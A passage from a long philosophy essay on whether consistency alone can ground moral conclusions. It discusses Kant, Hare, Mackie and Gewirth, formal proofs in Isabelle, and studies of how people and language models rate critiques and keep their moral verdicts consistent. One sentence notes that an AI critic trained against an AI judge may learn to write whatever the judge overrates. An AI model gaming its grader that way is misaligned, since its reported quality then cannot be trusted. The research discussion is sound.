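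Harmless maxims can also fail Kant's test. Suppose I go to the shop when it opens to avoid the queue. If everyone who wanted to avoid the queue did this, a queue would form at opening time, and my plan would defeat itself as the false promise does. But there is nothing wrong with shopping early. A defender of Kant could say that my real maxim is to shop whenever the shop is quiet, which everyone can act on. This correction is sensible, but we make it because we already know that shopping early is harmless.

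In a more serious example that Singh mentions, critics of Kant worry that a man's maxim of marrying a man would fail Kant's test because there would be no more children if all men did so. Kantians often reply that his actual maxim is to marry the person he loves. Again, the test gives the right answer only after someone has decided which facts about the act matter.

### Whether the test is empty

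G. W. F. Hegel objected to Kant's test in 1821, arguing that a world without property or human life contains no contradiction. On his view, theft and murder contradict something only if we have already decided that property and life should exist. If he is right, the test gives results only to people who bring their own moral values to it.

Defenders of the practical reading have a good reply to this. The borrower doesn't have to value the practice of promising, because the contradiction comes from her own purpose of getting the money. Olson treats the case of murder for a job the same way. Karli wants to get the job and keep it securely, which she can't do if everyone murders their rivals and someone else wants the job too.

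However, the result now depends on her purpose. Suppose Karli kills Jan out of hatred, and nobody hates Karli. If everyone killed the people they hated, Jan would still die and Karli would be safe, so her maxim would still work. Olson might reply that Karli can never be certain that nobody hates her. He uses a similar point to justify his assumption about rival candidates. But under that reply, the murder is wrong because Karli may have enemies, which has nothing to do with Jan.

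### Formal versions of Kant's test

Singh put the test into Isabelle, a *proof assistant* (a program that checks formal proofs and helps to find them). Singh started from a logic of obligation that other researchers had built in Isabelle. A companion program that searches for counterexamples found that the Formula of Universal Law does not follow from this logic, so Singh added it as an axiom. The program then found a model in which the enlarged system is true, which shows that the system is consistent.

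This shows that Kant's test requires more than consistency. Even if the borrower's maxim contradicts itself when everyone adopts it, we need a further principle to conclude that acting on it is wrong. Singh added that principle to the system as an assumption.

Singh also found that the axiom leads to a contradiction if it covers badly formed maxims such as "When I eat breakfast, I will eat breakfast to eat breakfast." The final version therefore excludes maxims whose circumstances already contain the act or the goal. The formal work thus produced a condition that, according to Singh, philosophers had not discussed.

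The proof that lying is wrong also requires a definition of lying and an assumption about trust. Singh defines a lie as knowingly saying something false for a purpose that requires someone to believe it, and assumes that if everyone says a particular false thing, nobody will believe it. A joke doesn't depend on anyone believing it, so the system classifies jokes as permissible. The distinction between lies and jokes comes from Korsgaard, and the computer confirmed that both verdicts follow from the definitions and assumptions.

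The result about the murderer at the door is less impressive, because it confirms Korsgaard's verdict without checking her argument for it. She argues that you may lie to a murderer who asks where his victim is, because he is hiding his intentions. He thinks you don't know he is a murderer, so he would believe you even if everyone lied to murderers. Singh added assumptions about belief and universal behaviour to the system to represent this argument, and proved in Isabelle that the lie is permissible. But according to a comment in the code, the proof doesn't use those assumptions, because they are too weak to produce a prohibition.

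Singh compared three systems on eight tests, such as whether obligations can conflict. The new system passed all eight, an earlier formalization by Moshe Kroy passed two, and the original logic passed none. But Singh used the same tests while developing the new system, so its perfect score is not independent evidence for it.

Olson later produced another version, with proofs on paper, which separates the two kinds of contradiction. The proof about false promises uses three facts besides Kant's rule:

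- Someone other than Karli wants money to travel.
- A promise to repay gets a person money only if the lender believes it.
- Lenders believe such promises only if nobody makes false ones.

If everyone who wants travel money makes false promises, then by the first fact at least one person besides Karli does so. By the third fact, nobody then believes promises to repay, so by the second, Karli's promise won't get her any money. But in acting on her maxim, she wills that her promise will get her the money.

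The third fact isn't true, since people have always made some false promises and lenders still lend. It would also make Olson's rules forbid even honest borrowing, because it implies that if one person anywhere has made a false promise, no promise to repay can get anyone money. Olson acknowledges that promising survives occasional abuse and plans to add terms like "few" and "most". That would help, but someone would still have to find out how many false promises it takes to destroy trust.

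The proof about never helping others assumes that everyone wants leisure, that nobody can stay alive without help, and that a person has to be alive to will anything. It concludes that Karli must help someone, but the formula for this conclusion literally means that Karli must help someone *in order to have leisure time*, because Olson's formulas always attach a purpose to an act. A careful reader could notice this difference, but a program that checks only the proof's steps would miss it.

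### Hare's debtor

In *Freedom and Reason* (1963), Hare tried to get further by analysing the word "ought". He argued that moral judgments have two logical features: they are universalizable, which was a premise of the argument about the pond and the famine, and they are *prescriptive*, meaning that to make one is to tell people what to do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Richard Mervyn Hare* explains that, on Hare's view, "A ought to do this" entails the command "Let A do this", and that anyone who sincerely accepts it has an overriding desire for A to do it.

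LeMasters, in *Hare on Universalizability*, sets out Hare's main example. A owes money to B, B owes money to C, and the law allows creditors to have their debtors imprisoned. B is thinking about having A locked up:

1. B considers the judgment "I ought to have A imprisoned."
2. If he accepts it, he has to accept that anyone in his position ought to do the same, so C ought to have B imprisoned.
3. He then also has to accept "Let C have me imprisoned."
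4. He can't sincerely accept that.
5. So he can't accept the judgment he started with.

B can imagine owing money to C even if C isn't real, so Hare isn't warning B that C might retaliate. Hare asks what B says *now* about the imagined case, not what B would say if he were the debtor. Otherwise B could admit that he would object to prison if he were A, but add that this has nothing to do with his present opinion.

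Step 4 is a fact about B, not a logical truth. Hare accepted this and said the argument needs B's inclinations and some imagination as well as logic and the facts. He also wrote that these ingredients allow us "not indeed to arrive at an evaluative conclusion, but to reject an evaluative proposition", which is like the critic's role. B has to give up the claim that he *ought* to imprison A, but he can still say that it is morally indifferent whether he does, or make no moral judgment at all, and then have A locked up.

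The step from 2 to 3 is also open to doubt. A thief may believe that the judge ought to send her to prison and still want very much to be let off. Hare could say that she isn't using "ought" in its full sense. But many people accept that they deserve something they don't want, and it is odd to say that none of them really mean it.

### The fanatic

B can also accept step 3. Hare called someone a *fanatic* if he is so committed to an ideal that he doesn't mind whose interests it harms, including his own. A fanatical creditor says that debtors belong in prison and that C should have him locked up too. Hare thought few people could sincerely say this once they had imagined themselves in prison, but he agreed that anyone who did would be consistent. A Nazi who accepted that others should kill him if he turned out to be Jewish would also be consistent.

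Hare gave a stronger reply in *Moral Thinking* (1981). He argued that if you fully understand how much another person wants something, you want it just as much for the case in which you are that person. Suppose A wants to stay out of prison with a strength of 8, and B wants to see him punished with a strength of 5. Once B fully understands A's situation, he also wants, with a strength of 8, not to go to prison if he were A. This outweighs his wish to punish A, so he should leave A alone. With ten such debtors, B would need a wish stronger than 80 to justify imprisoning them. Hare's method would support a fanatic who wanted it that much, but Hare thought such people were very unlikely to exist.

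This is close to utilitarianism, as Hare intended. *Form and Substance in R.M. Hare's Utilitarianism* (Coetzee, 1992) describes how Hare developed his early ideas about moral language into the claim that rational people must adopt utilitarian solutions to moral disputes.

The weak point is the claim about understanding. I may know how badly I would want heroin if I were addicted, and still want people to refuse it to me then. If so, the fanatic can fully understand how much A fears prison without acquiring any wish to spare him. Hare could insist that the fanatic give A's wish equal weight, but then he would be relying on a moral principle.

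J. L. Mackie raises a different objection in *Rights, utility, and universalization* (1984). He argues that adding up people's interests fails to respect them as separate persons, and proposes a theory based on individual rights. In his reply, *Rights, utility, and universalization* (1984), Hare finds it "rather mysterious" that people who believe in equal concern should object when utilitarians give equal weight to equal interests. But one can also show equal concern by giving each person rights that the interests of others can't outweigh. Mackie and Hare disagree about what equality requires, and each can hold his view without contradicting himself.

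### Mackie's three stages

In *Ethics: Inventing Right and Wrong* (1977), Mackie distinguished three stages of universalization, each more demanding than the last. These stages help show where moral content enters Hare's argument. Suppose a man plays the drums at midnight and keeps his downstairs neighbour awake.

| Stage | What it asks of the drummer | What he can still say |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Ignoring who is who | Would you let anyone else in the same situation do this? | "Upstairs tenants may play at midnight" |
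| 2. Putting yourself in the other person's place | Would you accept that rule if you lived downstairs? | "Yes, I like hearing drums" |
| 3. Taking on the other person's tastes and ideals | Would you accept it if you lived downstairs and hated drums? | Only something that takes account of his neighbour's dislike of drums |

The first stage rules out "I may do it because I am me", but little else. Don Locke, one of the critics LeMasters discusses, imagines a man called Nimrod Q. Poindexter who believes that people with that name ought to rule. Hare could reply that moral principles can't contain names, but Nimrod could then replace his name with a long description that happens to fit only him, and his principle would pass the first stage.

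In the debtor example, Hare asks B to imagine being the one in debt (the second stage) and to treat A's inclinations as if they were his own (the third). The fanatic gets through the second stage because he keeps his ideal in the imagined case, just as the drummer keeps his love of drums. To stop him, Hare needs the third stage and a rule for weighing the fanatic's ideal against everyone else's wishes. At that point the argument relies on a particular view of how to treat people, not only on the meaning of "ought".

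Alasdair MacIntyre doubted that even the first stage is part of the meaning of moral words. His example was a man who says he ought to stay out of a war but can't condemn responsible people who fight. Locke answered that the man may think they are acting wrongly without blaming them. That is a good answer for some pacifists, but others do think that people in the same position may choose differently. MacIntyre also mentioned Captain Oates, who walked out into the Antarctic snow to give his companions a better chance. We can admire Oates without saying that he, or anyone else in his place, ought to have done it. If Oates himself thought "I ought to do this", Hare would say that he was committed to the same judgment about others. But Oates may have thought only that it would be a good thing to do, which doesn't imply that anyone has a duty to do it.

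### Gewirth's argument

The American philosopher Alan Gewirth started from action instead of moral language. He argued that anyone who does anything on purpose has to accept that all agents have rights to freedom and well-being. He called this conclusion the *Principle of Generic Consistency*. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller (2019), in *Harnessing Higher-Order (Meta-)Logic to Represent and Reason with Complex Ethical Theories*, give the main steps, which run roughly as follows:

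1. I act voluntarily for some purpose.
2. So I regard that purpose as good.
3. I need freedom and well-being to achieve any purpose at all.
4. So my freedom and well-being are necessary goods for me.
5. So I have a right to my freedom and well-being, which means that other people ought not to interfere with them.
6. So every agent with purposes has a right to freedom and well-being.

If the argument works, it succeeds where Hare's failed. The fanatic and the amoralist both have purposes, so neither could escape it by having unusual desires or refusing to use the word "ought". But it would show only that every agent has to *accept* these rights. Gewirth says as much when he describes his method as drawing out the judgments that all agents necessarily make.

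The last step is less doubtful than it looks, because it needs only the first of Mackie's stages. If I have the right simply because I am an agent, then so does every other agent. The disputed move is from step 4 to step 5. A footballer needs the ball to score, which gives her a reason to keep it, and she will try hard to do so. But she doesn't think her opponents *ought* not to take it, because her need gives them no reason to leave her alone.

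Gewirth would say that freedom is different because I need it for everything I do. If I deny that others ought not to interfere with it, I have to accept that they may interfere, and so that I may lose what I must have. But "they may interfere" can mean either that they break no rule by interfering or that I won't oppose it. I can accept the first and still do everything I can to stop them. Bernard Williams objected along these lines that opposing interference doesn't commit me to any rule about what other people may do.

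### What Isabelle confirmed about Gewirth

Fuenmayor and Benzmüller put Gewirth's whole argument into Isabelle, which can verify it on an ordinary laptop in less than a second. To handle the word "I", they used David Kaplan's theory of such words, on which "I am here now" is true whenever anyone says it, even though the speaker could have been somewhere else. This let them confirm Gewirth's claim that the argument can move from "I" to all agents without assuming a universal moral principle.

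They found that Gewirth's argument also needed some premises that he had not stated:

| Added premise | What it contributes |
|---|---|
| If something is necessarily good from an agent's point of view, and it is possible, then it ought to be the case | Turns the agent's need into an obligation |
| If something ought to be the case, then it ought to be possible | Turns the obligation to have freedom into an obligation that it be possible to have it |
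| Someone interferes with a state of affairs exactly when that state is not actually possible | Turns that into an obligation that nobody interfere |

It then follows that I have a right, because Fuenmayor and Benzmüller define a right to something as an obligation that nobody interfere with a person's having it.

The disputed move is in the first of these premises, which begins with what is good *for me* and ends with what *ought to be the case*. The "ought" in the formula doesn't belong to any particular agent. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller describe it as an instrumental obligation, which suggests advice to me about how to get what I want, but by the end of the proof it has become an obligation on everybody else. Anyone who agrees with the footballer's opponents can reject this premise without disputing any step the computer checked.

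The third premise is doubtful for another reason. It implies that if an earthquake makes it impossible for someone to have freedom and well-being, some individual must be interfering with them.

Isabelle confirmed that the conclusion follows from the premises and definitions. A companion program confirmed that the axioms are consistent by finding a model in which they are all true. The model contains only one individual, so it doesn't show how the rights of different people fit together. Neither program checked that the premises are true. *Designing Normative Theories for Ethical and Legal Reasoning* (2019), which describes the same project, says that automated provers helped reveal and fix some "minor" issues in Gewirth's argument. The issues may be logically minor, but one of the repairs contains the step that Gewirth's critics reject.

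In 2014, András Kornai suggested that Gewirth's principle could make advanced AI systems safe, a proposal that Fuenmayor and Benzmüller mention. He reasoned that a system that recognized itself and humans as agents would have to respect human rights or contradict itself. But a system could reject the first added premise without contradiction, and would then have no logical reason to accept the conclusion. Its designers could build the premise in, but that would mean giving it a moral principle, much like programming it to respect human rights.

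### What follows without a moral premise

Suppose someone thinks that every act is permissible. This view is consistent, and it is universalizable because it treats similar cases alike, even when the person who holds it is the victim. If consistency and universalizability were enough to show that some act was wrong, this view would be inconsistent. So these two requirements alone can't show that any act is wrong, whether murder or a false promise.

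Kant and Gewirth would reply that nobody who acts for a purpose can hold such a view. But to show this, they need more than consistency. Kant needs the principle that it is wrong to act on a maxim that fails his test, and Gewirth needs a premise that leads from an agent's needs to what others ought to do. Hare himself said of universalizability that "no moral judgement or principle of substance follows from the thesis alone".

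Consistency alone might give us at most the first of Mackie's stages. If Hare is right about moral language, a person who makes moral judgments can't exempt himself merely because he is himself. This requirement rules out one kind of excuse, but it doesn't determine what anyone should do. Nye's aristocrat can satisfy it by agreeing that gentlemen should beat him if he ever turns out to be a peasant.

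People who already have some moral beliefs can draw much stronger conclusions from consistency. Suppose B not only hates the idea of C having him imprisoned but also believes it would be *wrong*. Then unless there is a relevant difference between the two cases, he has to conclude that it would be wrong to imprison A. This result is stronger than that of Hare's argument, because B can no longer say that the matter is morally indifferent and lock A up anyway. But it depends on B's belief about his own case, and if he is wrong about that, he may be wrong about A too.

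## How well people and AI systems judge proposed flaws

According to the strong thesis, anyone shown a refutation can confirm it at once, as Cephalus did. Researchers have tested something close to this by having several people separately judge the same proposed flaws and comparing their answers. If the thesis is right, those answers should mostly agree.

### Attacking and repairing definitions

Drucker and Mahowald had language models play a game that philosophy graduate students play. One player defines a word, another describes a case that the definition gets wrong, and the first player repairs the definition. Drucker, a philosopher, wrote a simple opening definition for each of 20 words, such as "a person you like who also likes you" for "friend". One copy of a model then proposed a counterexample and another revised the definition, for up to 50 rounds.

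The two authors and three graduate students each judged 60 of the counterexamples, taken from early rounds that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had played against itself. They could reject a counterexample if the definition already gave the right answer about the case, or if the case was confusing, unrealistic or irrelevant. On average they accepted 32 per cent, while Opus accepted 60 per cent of the same set.

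Some proposed counterexamples were easy to judge. Opus's proposed counterexample to "a game is an activity done for fun" was a stressed professional poker player who isn't enjoying himself, and everyone accepted it. Its proposed counterexample to a definition of "neighbour" that required close proximity was a rural family whose nearest neighbour lives two miles away. Everyone rejected that one because two miles can be close in the country.

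On many others the raters disagreed. Any two of them gave the same answer on between 57 and 78 per cent of the counterexamples, but these figures make their agreement look better than it was, because people who reject most of what they see will often agree by luck. Suppose two raters each accept 32 per cent at random. They will both accept about 10 per cent and both reject about 46 per cent, so they will agree on about 56.5 per cent without having read anything. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this:

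kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. If our two raters agreed on 68 per cent of the counterexamples, their kappa would be 0.115 ÷ 0.435, or about 0.26. Among the ten pairs of real raters, kappa ranged from 0.10 to 0.38. These pairs agreed more often than they would have by chance, but this is far from the immediate agreement that the strong thesis predicts.

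Someone who receives a report of a flaw doesn't know in advance whether the flaw is real. If one trained person accepts the report and another rejects it, at least one of them has misjudged it, unless they understood the definition differently. Such disagreements matter even if, as a defender could argue, the thesis is only about real flaws and many of the reported ones were not real.

Even a short definition can be as ambiguous as a moral principle. One definition said that to accuse is "to say someone did something wrong", and the counterexample was a mother telling her child, "You left the milk out again." Three of the five raters accepted the counterexample, and a fourth thought the definition already covered the case. The fifth pointed out that the definition could mean either saying that someone did a thing which is in fact wrong, or saying that what they did was wrong.

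Opus and the individual raters disagreed in 108 of 300 comparisons, and in 96 of those Opus had accepted what the person rejected. Together with the acceptance rates, that gives the following breakdown:

| | Opus accepted | Opus rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Person accepted | 84 | 12 |
| Person rejected | 96 | 108 |

When Opus 4.5 rejected a counterexample, a person agreed 90 per cent of the time, compared with only 47 per cent when it accepted one. So Opus was fairly good at rejecting bad counterexamples, but its acceptance was a poor guide to whether a counterexample was good. For instance, Opus accepted children's make-believe without rules as a game, citing developmental psychologists and game theorists, but four of the five raters denied that it was one. The raters wrote shorter, less confident comments, such as "edge case" or "seems totally fine".

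These results bear mainly on the descriptive check. The raters judged whether a word fitted a case, not whether anyone had acted wrongly, though a few of the words, such as "lie", "cheat" and "forgive", matter in ethics. Anthropic has since released stronger models, so the figures for Opus 4.5 may understate what current models can do.

### Why the longer games did not help

In the 50-round games, models from three companies took turns at random. Opus accepted 48 per cent of the first counterexamples but 9 per cent of the last ones. Meanwhile, the average definition grew from 11 words to 95. Since Opus accepts about twice as many counterexamples as people do, people would probably accept even fewer of the last ones.

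Opus also rated the definitions for accuracy, and its ratings stopped rising after the second round, so better definitions probably don't explain the falling success rate of counterexamples. Drucker and Mahowald suggest that many repairs were responses to problems that didn't exist. A model that accepts a bad counterexample adds a clause to deal with it, which makes the definition longer and gives the next model more to attack. When Opus played alone, the requirement that an expert must understand principles, not just know a lot, came and went about four times in a typical ten-round game. Showing the models the full history of the game made almost no difference.

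The choice of words may explain this result, since philosophers have long disputed whether "game" can be defined at all. But models have also struggled to find counterexamples where nobody could dispute the answer. *Can Language Models Falsify?* (Sinha, Goel and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 324 faulty programs submitted to programming competitions. Each program gave correct answers for many inputs and a wrong answer for at least one. A model had to find an input that made the program fail, and a computer then ran the faulty program and a correct one on that input and compared the results.

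The best model found inputs that exposed the mistakes in under 9 per cent of the programs. Judging by its competition rating, it could have solved about 48 per cent of the same problems from scratch. Letting models run code didn't raise the best score, and giving them a correct program to compare with barely helped. The comparison is a little unfair to the models, because Sinha and colleagues picked subtle mistakes and dropped programs that random inputs could break. The models also date from early 2025 and are long out of date. Still, they seem to have been worse at exposing mistakes in programs than at writing correct ones.

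Checking, by contrast, took no judgment, but only because the computer had a correct program to compare with. No comparable program exists for checking the verdict that the surgeon in Transplant doesn't have to operate.

### Rating arguments instead of conclusions

Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025), in *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, tried to avoid relying on a correct answer. They think that on philosophical questions it is easier to evaluate an argument than the conclusion it supports, especially if one knows which arguments people have already made. For example, one objection to utilitarianism is that it gives no sensible answers when there are infinitely many people. Utilitarians and their critics can agree that this is a serious problem for some versions of the view but hardly matters to someone who has said they are discussing only finite populations.

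The researchers collected 442 short texts that defend a position, on topics including ethics, politics, decision theory and AI safety, and 951 critiques of those texts. Language models had written about half the critiques. The raters scored each critique from 0 to 1 in several ways, of which two matter most:

- *Centrality* is how much damage the position would suffer if the claims under attack were false.
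- *Strength* is how far the critique succeeds in refuting those claims.

Multiplying centrality by strength gives the share of the position that the critique refutes. The objection about infinite populations might have a strength of 0.9, but against a view about finite populations its centrality is close to 0, and so is the product. If a critique half refutes a claim that the whole position depends on, the product is 0.5, and a reader who had found the position wholly convincing should now be about half as confident in it. Raters often disagreed about how much to attribute to centrality and how much to strength, so the researchers compared only the product.

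Four raters independently scored the same 52 critiques to see how far people could agree, and two more scored some of them. They then discussed their differences for seven to eight hours in meetings, and further in writing, with instructions not to change a rating merely because others disagreed. Error here is roughly the average distance between two sets of scores, with half the weight on a critique's overall score. The raters' errors against the final average ranged from 0.081 to 0.127 before the discussion and from 0.058 to 0.069 afterwards. GPT-5, OpenAI's leading model at the time and the best of those tested, had an error of 0.169.

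That comparison favours the people, because the final average includes their own revised scores. It is fairer to compare everyone with the first ratings of Emery Cooper, who rated nearly the whole dataset:

| Rater | Critiques rated | Rater's error | GPT-5's error on the same critiques |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caspar Oesterheld | 209 | 0.139 | 0.208 |
| Chi Nguyen | 103 | 0.151 | 0.211 |
| Alexander Kastner | 127 | 0.159 | 0.204 |

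Each of them agreed with Cooper more closely than GPT-5 did, though for Kastner the margins of error overlap. But they were her collaborators, and people who write a scoring guide together may agree for reasons that outsiders don't share.

### What the raters could not settle

After the discussion, most of the large disagreements had shrunk to 0.3 or less. That is a loose standard, since one rater could still think a critique mostly succeeds while another thinks it mostly fails. Still, the study's best evidence for its underlying idea is that the raters came to agree closely on the strength of one critique while holding opposite views about whether its conclusion was true.

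Three disagreements remained large. In one, raters read the text differently and went on finding each other's readings implausible.

Another was about how strong an intuition is. The position was that a lack of money doesn't make anyone less free, because only interference by other people can do that. The critique compared two people who cannot walk, one born without legs and one whose legs the government had removed at birth. The critic found it odd to say that the first is free to walk and the second is not, when both have lived with the same limitation. The raters' overall scores ranged from 0.35 to 0.78. They all understood the case, and none disputed its facts, which the critic had made up. They differed over how odd it sounds, and Cooper and colleagues acknowledge that people's intuitions about such cases often agree with the conclusions they already hold.

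The third concerned a proposal for the state to make every residential district match the country's ethnic proportions, moving households if necessary. The critique was that people have a right to choose where and with whom they live. Scores ranged from 0.13 to 0.70, because the raters disagreed about how far the proposal already accounted for this. Anyone who recommends forced relocation presumably knows that it restricts people's choices and thinks the restriction is justified. They would then learn nothing new from the objection, but if they have underestimated how much that freedom matters, it may be the most important one to raise.

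Differences of interpretation generally caused the raters more trouble than differences of intuition. This is mildly encouraging, because a writer can clear up an ambiguity, while nobody knows how to make two people share an intuition about a case. But the dataset covers many topics besides ethics, and critiques that all relied on verdicts about cases might have given the raters more trouble.

### Later models

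For *Language Models as Critical Thinking Tools* (2024), Ye, Moore and colleagues interviewed 21 professional philosophers. None was convinced that the models of the time could reliably help with serious critical thinking. The philosophers complained that the models were bland, passive and unwilling to judge anything.

Scores have risen since then. In *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index*, Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026) describe an enlarged dataset of 1,461 critiques of 560 positions. According to Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, a model's score on this dataset is the correlation between its overall ratings and the experts' average, multiplied by 100. The researchers estimate that even an ideal judge would score about 85, because the experts' ratings are inconsistent.

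In August 2026 the best models still scored well below that, and Cooper and colleagues guessed that scores would start to level off near the ceiling about a year later. The highest score they report, 73.6 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, is on an index that gives the critiques 60 per cent of the weight. The other 40 per cent comes from questions about decision theory and a test of whether models' own answers are consistent.

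A score of 85 would mean that a model agreed with these raters about as closely as the noise in their ratings allows. It wouldn't show that the raters were right, or how well the model judges moral questions in particular. *Beyond Ethical Alignment*, which tested openly available models on moral reasoning alone, reported persistent weaknesses, especially when a model had to infer a plausible explanation instead of deducing what follows from given premises.

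### Flaws that are not there

One text in the 2025 dataset claims to derive a moral conclusion from purely factual premises:

1. One of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs is that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.
2. All of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true.
3. So Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.

One critique objects that the first premise already contains an "ought". Three raters gave this objection overall scores of 0, 0 and 0.05, while Claude Opus 4, a 2025 model, gave it 0.9. The objection fails because the first premise only reports what Aunt Dahlia believes, and somebody who thinks nothing is ever morally required could accept it. A better critique, which the same raters scored at 0.95 or higher, points to the second premise, which says that all her beliefs are true. Since these include her beliefs about what people ought to do, the premise implies that people ought to do what she thinks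 they ought to do.

This mistake is easy to expose once explained, but also easy to make. The critique is short and confidently worded, and it is right that the argument fails but wrong about where it fails.

AI critics also report flaws that don't exist. CriticGPT, a model OpenAI introduced in 2024 to help people find errors in computer code, sometimes reported bugs that weren't there. Programmers can check such reports by running the code. For philosophical critiques, a natural safeguard is to have a second model screen the first one's reports, but the second model may accept the same false ones.

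*Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* describes an experiment with such a screen. A fairly small model, Qwen 3.6-27B, scored critiques that a human expert had scored at 0.1 or lower. It gave scores of at least 0.9 to 29 per cent of those written by models and 10 per cent of those written by people. After training on a few hundred expert ratings, it gave none of them a score that high.

The untrained model may have been responding to the fluent, confident style of AI writing. But the dataset was built to include AI-written critiques that had fooled or divided AI judges, which would also explain part of the gap. The samples are also small, and 29 per cent here means about 17 critiques. The training does seem to have taught the model more than a style to avoid, because the trained model kept its advantage over the untrained one on reworded critiques.

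A better AI judge would be useful for screening proposed flaws, but if developers train a critic to score well with it, the critic may learn to write whatever the judge overrates. The researchers expect this to be a major problem.

### What a false report costs

People can confirm a reported flaw quickly when a logical or descriptive check settles it. For example, running a program on an input shows whether it fails on that input. Most readers can see within a minute or two that reporting Aunt Dahlia's belief doesn't commit anyone to sharing it, and that poker is a game even for a player who hates it. Confirmation takes much longer when someone must first decide what the author meant or had already allowed for. When the alleged flaw depends on how strongly a case strikes people, discussion may not settle the matter at all.

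Cooper and colleagues estimate that judging a short text and critique takes 5 to 15 minutes on average. After the original ratings, their meetings added an average of about nine minutes for each of the 52 critiques, or about 35 minutes of expert time if four people attended.

Suppose a critic sends someone 100 reports, each of which takes ten minutes to check. If 32 are real, the share that human raters judged real among the early counterexamples, the person spends about 31 minutes for every real flaw. If only 9 are real, as in the last round of the long games, finding each one takes nearly two hours. In the first case, the person could check only the reports that Opus 4.5 accepts. If it performs as it did on the 60 counterexamples, about 60 reports would remain, 28 of them real. The person would then spend about 21 minutes for every real flaw but would miss four.

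Mistakes in checking cost more than time. Suppose the person accepts 80 per cent of real flaws and also, by mistake, 20 per cent of false ones. The table shows what they end up believing:

| Real flaws among 100 reports | Real flaws accepted | False reports accepted | Share of accepted reports that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 25.6 | 13.6 | 65% |
| 9 | 7.2 | 18.2 | 28% |

The person is equally careful in both rows. In the second, most of the flaws they accept don't exist, because the critic sent so many false reports. Someone who knows how often a critic is wrong can demand more evidence before accepting a report, but will then also reject more real flaws.

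Accepting a false report can also do harm later. Someone who revises a moral principle to fix a flaw it never had may end up with a worse principle, as the models did with their 95-word definitions. A false report can also hide a real flaw. A reader who accepts the bad critique of the argument about Aunt Dahlia will correctly conclude that the argument fails, but will have no reason to examine the second premise, where the problem is.

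## Testing an AI system's moral judgments for consistency

A critic can also test an AI system's moral verdicts by looking for ones that cannot all be right. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) proposed this method in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* for tasks where people can't tell whether a single answer is correct, either because the system is better at the task than they are or because nobody knows the answer.

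The method relies on cases where we know how the correct answers must be related without knowing what they are. For example, if a forecaster gives Argentina a 50 per cent chance of winning the World Cup, it should give Argentina at least a 50 per cent chance of surviving the group stage. If it gives less, it has made at least one mistake, even though nobody knows yet who will win.

The researchers' legal example comes closer to ethics. They gave OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo, now long out of date, the records of 1,560 suspects and asked whether each should get bail. They also wrote ten altered records for each suspect, some better and some worse, and left everything else unchanged. In 78 cases, or 5 per cent, the model denied bail on the original record but granted it on a worse one. One suspect would have got bail if he had committed an additional crime. We can write the problem as an inconsistent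 set:

1. This suspect should not get bail.
2. The same suspect with a further felony on his record should get bail.
3. A worse record never makes the case for bail stronger.

The model supplied the first two claims and the researchers supplied the third. Claim 3 concerns how to treat suspects and is not a truth of logic, but hardly anyone would dispute it. The test is also easier to defend than a comparison between the pond and the famine, because the researchers altered the original record themselves. They therefore know the only difference between the two versions, and that difference counts against bail.

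Fluri and colleagues assume that each question has a correct answer, even if nobody can find it. Someone who denies that moral questions have correct answers can still use the test, but only to show that a system's verdicts are inconsistent with each other.

### A moral test from start to finish

Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2026), in *Incoherent by Design?*, applied the idea to moral dilemmas. They tested whether a model answers consistently within one school of ethics, since answers from different schools would naturally conflict. They used four dilemmas and three schools: deontology (judging acts by rules and duties), utilitarianism, and virtue ethics (focusing on the character of the person acting). For each dilemma and school, they wrote three versions of the question without naming the school. They put all 36 questions to three models.

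In one dilemma, the manager of a library system with limited funds can expand the busy branches or spread the money across smaller ones. The test of Meta's Llama model on the utilitarian versions went like this:

1. One version said that funding small rural branches would give internet access and education to people who had no alternative, a benefit that outweighed convenience for city dwellers. Another said that spreading the money evenly would overwhelm the busy branches and reduce total library use. Both ended, "Is this morally correct?"
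2. Llama answered the first by calling it morally justifiable, and morally correct, to fund the smaller branches. It answered the second by saying that favouring the busy branches could be justifiable on utilitarian grounds, although a more equal approach would meet everyone's needs.
3. Human annotators and agents based on Google's Gemini translated the answers into modal logic, which has symbols for what is possible, necessary, obligatory or permissible. The first answer became "spreading the money is obligatory". The second became, roughly, "favouring the busy branches may be permissible".
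4. The researchers compared the translations. If spreading the money is obligatory, favouring the busy branches is not permissible, so they counted a contradiction.

The contradiction depends on the translation of "morally correct", which can mean that an act is required or only that there is nothing wrong with it. If Llama's answer means that the manager *may* spread the money, it is consistent with saying that she may also favour the busy branches.

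The two versions also differ in the effect of funding small branches, which is a large benefit in one and a loss in the other. A utilitarian is supposed to change their answer when the expected benefits change, so this may be a relevant difference.

Nokhiz and colleagues report contradiction rates of up to 78 per cent. The highest rate comes from one combination of dilemma and school, in which seven of nine pairs of answers conflicted. The table gives the number of conflicting pairs in each combination, out of nine (three from each model).

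| Dilemma | Deontology | Utilitarianism | Virtue ethics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telling a dying mother with dementia that her dead husband is at the shop | 7 | 1 | 0 |
| Dividing money between library branches | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Funding palliative care for ten children instead of screening that would save 50 adults a year | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Dismissing a remorseful employee who has broken the rules | 0 | 3 | 1 |

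Altogether, 19 of the 108 pairs conflicted, or about 18 per cent.

Even the 78 per cent is doubtful. In the deontological versions of the dementia case, the first question is whether it is correct to lie to the mother, and the other two are about telling her the truth. A model could consistently answer yes to the first and no to the others. In the pair of answers from Llama that the researchers work through, the right choice depends on motives and consequences in one, and on long-term consequences and weighing honesty against the need to protect her in the other. A person could believe both, so they are not inconsistent, but the researchers treat them as conflicting because they "do not completely align".

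The models were also small, with between 7 and 20 billion parameters, and each answered each version only once. A model may give different answers to the same question, so this design cannot separate random variation from the effect of wording. Nokhiz and colleagues acknowledge several of these limits, including the small number of dilemmas, possible unintended cues in the questions and the nuance lost in translation. They conclude that a system must be coherent before anyone can align it with human values. Whether or not that is right, their data are weak evidence about how coherent today's leading systems are.

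### Changing how a story is told

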